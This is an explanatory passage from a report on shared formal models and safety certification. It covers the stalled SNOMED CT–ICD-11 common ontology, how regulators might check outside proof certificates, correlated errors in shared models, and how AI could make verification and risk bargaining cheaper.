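Organizations that share a model have to decide who has the authority to change a definition and whose needs come first, however well the model is stored. The owners of SNOMED CT and the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) faced both questions when they tried to build a common ontology.

The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains the ICD, which countries use to count deaths and illnesses. Clinicians use SNOMED CT to record the details of each patient's care. *Report of ICD-11 Revision Review* (Roberts, Greenberg and Richardsson, 2015), an external review for WHO, describes terminologies such as SNOMED CT as inputs and classifications such as the ICD as outputs.

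Clinical vocabularies and statistical lists need different structures. Chute and Çelik (2021) point out in *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure* that stomach cancer is both a cancer and a gastrointestinal illness. A clinical vocabulary can include it under both categories, but a statistical list must include it under only one to avoid counting the same patient twice.

In 2010, WHO and SNOMED International, then called IHTSDO, signed an agreement and set up a joint advisory group. Rodrigues, Robinson and colleagues report in *Semantic Alignment between ICD-11 and SNOMED CT* that the group agreed a simple mapping between the two systems would not be enough. It planned instead to build a common ontology from a revised and expanded part of SNOMED CT. This ontology would form the core of the *Foundation*, the large network of medical concepts behind ICD-11.

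The common ontology would contain only universal truths, such as that every thrombosis affects the vascular system. The ICD also has counting rules, for example that a thrombosis in pregnancy belongs in a separate category. These would become queries on the ontology. In simplified form, the query for the ordinary category would be:

Thrombosis(x) and not InPregnancy(x)

This design was sensible because it let each organization keep its own structure while both used the same definition of thrombosis. Rodrigues and colleagues hoped the two organizations would eventually share maintenance too.

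By early 2015, the team had compared 16,751 ICD-11 entities, about 43% of the Foundation, with SNOMED CT:

- 49.8% matched an existing SNOMED CT concept.
- 29.4% needed a new SNOMED CT concept.
- 6.3% could be expressed by combining existing concepts.
- 8.8% were mainly leftover categories, such as "other specified" diseases.
- 5.4% needed further discussion, and possibly changes to how SNOMED CT represents meaning.

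Whenever two definitions disagreed, a joint team had to find out why. Then either a working group of the joint advisory group changed the ICD text or SNOMED CT's editors changed their logical definition. The team then ran the comparison again.

Meanwhile, WHO was under pressure to finish ICD-11, which had already slipped from 2015 to 2017. Roberts and colleagues report that in 2013 the UN Statistical Commission feared ICD-11 might be too complex for countries to implement, and the EU's statistics office said it would strongly oppose adopting a version with missing or incomplete guidelines. The reviewers advised WHO to limit its goals for 2017 to the statistical list for deaths and illnesses. They also found that the work with SNOMED CT lacked a clear roadmap with agreed deadlines, and that the two organizations still had to agree on how to update their products together.

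WHO (2015) accepted the narrower goal and moved the target for adoption to 2018. It promised only to publish a short note setting out a common understanding on SNOMED CT. Its 2017 project plan, *ICD-11 Joint Linearization for Mortality and Morbidity Statistics*, still followed the reviewers' advice to keep a "tight focus" on the statistical list.

SNOMED International's *World Health Organization*, an undated account of the partnership, says that once WHO concentrated on the statistical list, the collaboration did too. SNOMED International's members asked first for a map from SNOMED CT to that list, the kind of product the advisory group had thought insufficient.

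Chute, who led the steering group for the ICD revision, and Çelik, who led its software team at WHO, wrote in 2021 that work on the ontology layer "was not completed". More than 3,000 ICD-11 entities do have formal definitions, which help software recognize when two codings of a diagnosis are equivalent. But some codes did not fit strict logic, so the developers published the classification with looser "broader than" and "narrower than" relations.

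The two organizations tried again with a pilot mapping in 2021 and 2022. *Promoting interoperability between SNOMED CT and ICD-11* (Fung, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports exact SNOMED CT matches for 59% of 637 ICD-11 entities about endocrine diseases. In the other direction, only 32% of 1,893 SNOMED CT concepts had an exact match, and combining ICD-11 codes produced matches for another 15%. The paper recommends reconsidering the plan to put SNOMED CT into the Foundation. In October 2024, WHO (2024) announced that the organizations were "exploring" a framework to link their systems.

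None of these accounts gives a single reason why the common ontology was never finished. The order of events suggests that priorities mattered more than irreconcilable definitions. WHO had to give its member states a usable statistical list by a fixed date, and it could finish the list without the ontology. Roberts and colleagues also reported that the whole revision was short of staff.

WHO and SNOMED International own their products separately, which may have made cooperation harder. On its page about links with other terminologies, WHO contrasts its governance by member states with "commercial licensing arrangements", but there is no direct evidence that licensing ended the project.

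A and B could run into the same problem if B had to release new vehicles before A agreed to a new definition. Their agreement should specify who may change a shared term and what happens when one company can't wait for the other.

### Checking an outside certificate

Ammann wants certificates to keep their value when they pass between organizations, a goal that ARIA calls *artefact portability*. For example, a regulator might accept a vendor's safety case, or one team might build on another's verified component. The recipient needs good reason to believe the proof is about the system in question, and the vendor may have private information to protect.

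When a regulator receives B's certificate, the easiest part of checking it is confirming that the proof is valid. The regulator can run a trusted checker, list the axioms the proof depends on, and ask for an example state with a person near a moving vehicle. The example shows that the guarantee doesn't hold merely because the model allows no such state.

The regulator then has to confirm that the certificate covers the vehicles B actually uses. B can put a *cryptographic hash* in the certificate, a short fingerprint of the control software that in practice changes whenever the software does. A secure chip in each vehicle can report the fingerprint of the software loaded on that vehicle. But if B's workshop fits weaker brakes, the fingerprint stays the same, so someone also has to inspect the hardware.

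Checking that the model fits the building is the hardest part. B may have proved its vehicles safe for a warehouse with turnstiles that open only for badges, and now want to use the vehicles in a warehouse without turnstiles. The regulator has to compare each assumption with the new building, test the model against local records, and decide whether the specification covers everyone who needs protection.

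B may not want to reveal its software or its proof. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. B could use one to establish this statement:

"I have a proof, which your checker accepts, that the program with this fingerprint meets this specification in this model."

The regulator would learn that the proof is valid without seeing the proof or the program. This fully covers the first check, as long as the regulator can still read the specification and the assumptions.

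For the second check, a zero-knowledge proof can tie the certificate to a fingerprint. It can also show that a particular output came from the program with that fingerprint, but not that the vehicle in aisle 4 acted on that output or that its brakes match the model.

It helps least with the third check, because no calculation on B's files can establish how people behave in a new building. B could keep most of its model secret and prove that the model has certain properties, for example that it allows people to move at up to 4 metres per second. The regulator could also ask for a proof that the secret model permits every event in an agreed log. But the regulator would have to know which properties to ask about, and an assumption nobody thought of would stay hidden.

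Producing a zero-knowledge proof usually takes far more computation than running the same check openly, and proofs about large systems can be enormous. Ammann lists zero-knowledge proofs among several techniques that need further work before they suit this task. For many certificates, it may be simpler to let an inspector see B's files under a confidentiality agreement.

### Shared errors and mismatches

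If A and B used the same world model, the regulator would have only one model to examine, and the companies would avoid many of the mismatches between separate models. But an error in the model would affect both companies.

Suppose any model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. The table compares one shared model with two models whose flaws are independent:

| | One shared model | Two independent models |
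|---|---|---|
| Both companies wrong | 5% | 0.25% |
| At least one company wrong | 5% | 9.75% |

The average number of companies with a flawed model is 0.1 whether or not they share a model, but sharing makes it more likely that they are wrong at the same time.

Whether a shared model is safer than separate ones depends on how harm occurs. If one badly modelled vehicle can injure someone, the shared model is safer, because the chance that at least one company is wrong is about half as high. If harm occurs only when both companies fail, for example because B's vehicles act as a backup for A's, the shared model makes harm 20 times as likely. NATS's identical backup failed in this way.

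Separate models may also be mismatched. If the probability of a mismatch serious enough to cause harm is m, independent of flaws in the models themselves, sharing is safer once m exceeds about 4.8%, even where harm otherwise requires both companies to be wrong. Sharing may also reduce the 5% chance of a serious flaw, because the companies can pay for one thorough review instead of two cheaper ones. But the review would have to make a serious flaw 20 times less likely to match the 0.25% chance that two independent models are both wrong.

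Real models are seldom independent. Two teams may read the same textbooks, use the same AI system, or study buildings where everyone wears a badge. If each model has a 5% chance of being flawed, but a flaw in A's model raises the chance of one in B's to 30%, both are wrong 1.5% of the time, six times the figure for independent models. Companies that pay for separate models may therefore get less protection than they expect.

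A second model also helps because disagreement between models can reveal a flaw. In the braking example, anyone who compared the two walking speeds would have asked which was right, but a single shared model with the lower limit would have left no discrepancy to notice. A and B could share definitions and contracts but estimate quantities such as walking speeds separately, then investigate any large difference.

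### What AI makes cheaper

AI reduces the effort that much of this work takes. To show how quickly AI can now write software, Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Proofs have historically required much more effort as systems grow, and ARIA expects AI to change that. AI agents have already helped verify the xv6 operating system, and language models did much of the work on the formal model of x86-64 processors.

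If proofs took less work to produce, the companies could recertify for every new version of the model instead of putting off changes. When the owner changed the definition of Person, an AI agent could find every affected proof, try to repair each one, and report a counterexample where the repair failed.

They might also have less need to translate certificates. If B let A's verifier examine B's control software, A could have an AI agent prove that B's vehicles are safe in A's own world model. That model already includes visitors without badges, so A wouldn't need to match Person with BadgeHolder. A would still need an accurate description of B's sensors and brakes, and B would have to trust A with its software.

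But easier modelling could also increase the number of models that have to fit together. Ten organizations with one model each have 45 pairs of models. If an AI system helps each organization maintain five models, there are 1,125 pairs across organizations. Only some of these pairs would be used together, but someone would have to check the boundary between the models in each pair that was.

People still have to decide what the proofs should be about. AI can help them by finding cases that fit one definition but not the other. An AI agent could ask both companies whether a scooter rider, a visitor without a badge or a driver seated in a parked forklift counts as a Person. Most engineers would find it easier to answer these questions than to approve a formula. Ammann wants tools that reveal hidden assumptions in this way and help people express requirements they have never written down.

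The evidence that AI can do this reliably is mixed. In the ontology-matching tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted more than a quarter of the wrong correspondences it reviewed. It would still be useful to an engineer who checks every safety-relevant answer. But even a much better model can't determine what a company means by a term if the company has never decided.

Acceptable risk is a different kind of problem, because the parties may understand each other perfectly and still want different things. ARIA is interested in mathematical bargaining methods for such cases. One standard method, the *Nash bargaining solution*, chooses the agreement that maximizes the product of each side's gain over having no agreement. Suppose A and B have to divide a total limit of 10⁻⁶ strikes per hour, and each company's gain is proportional to its share. If A gets a fraction s, the method maximizes:

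s × (1 − s)

The solution is s = 0.5, so each company gets half, even if A's vehicles earn far more than B's. An AI system could calculate this kind of solution for many parties and much more complicated preferences.

The calculation treats the total limit as given and considers only the two companies' gains. The people who walk the aisles bear most of the risk but have no share in the product. Ammann therefore also wants ways for those affected to deliberate over acceptable risks. AI could summarize their views or show them what a limit means in practice, but someone still has to decide who takes part and whether the result binds the companies.

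Today's AI might have helped the SNOMED CT and ICD-11 project more than AI could in 2015. It could draft thousands of the missing concepts and recheck the whole ontology after every change, which would have eased the staff shortage. WHO and SNOMED International would still have had to agree on a schedule for joint updates and on who had the final say over a definition.
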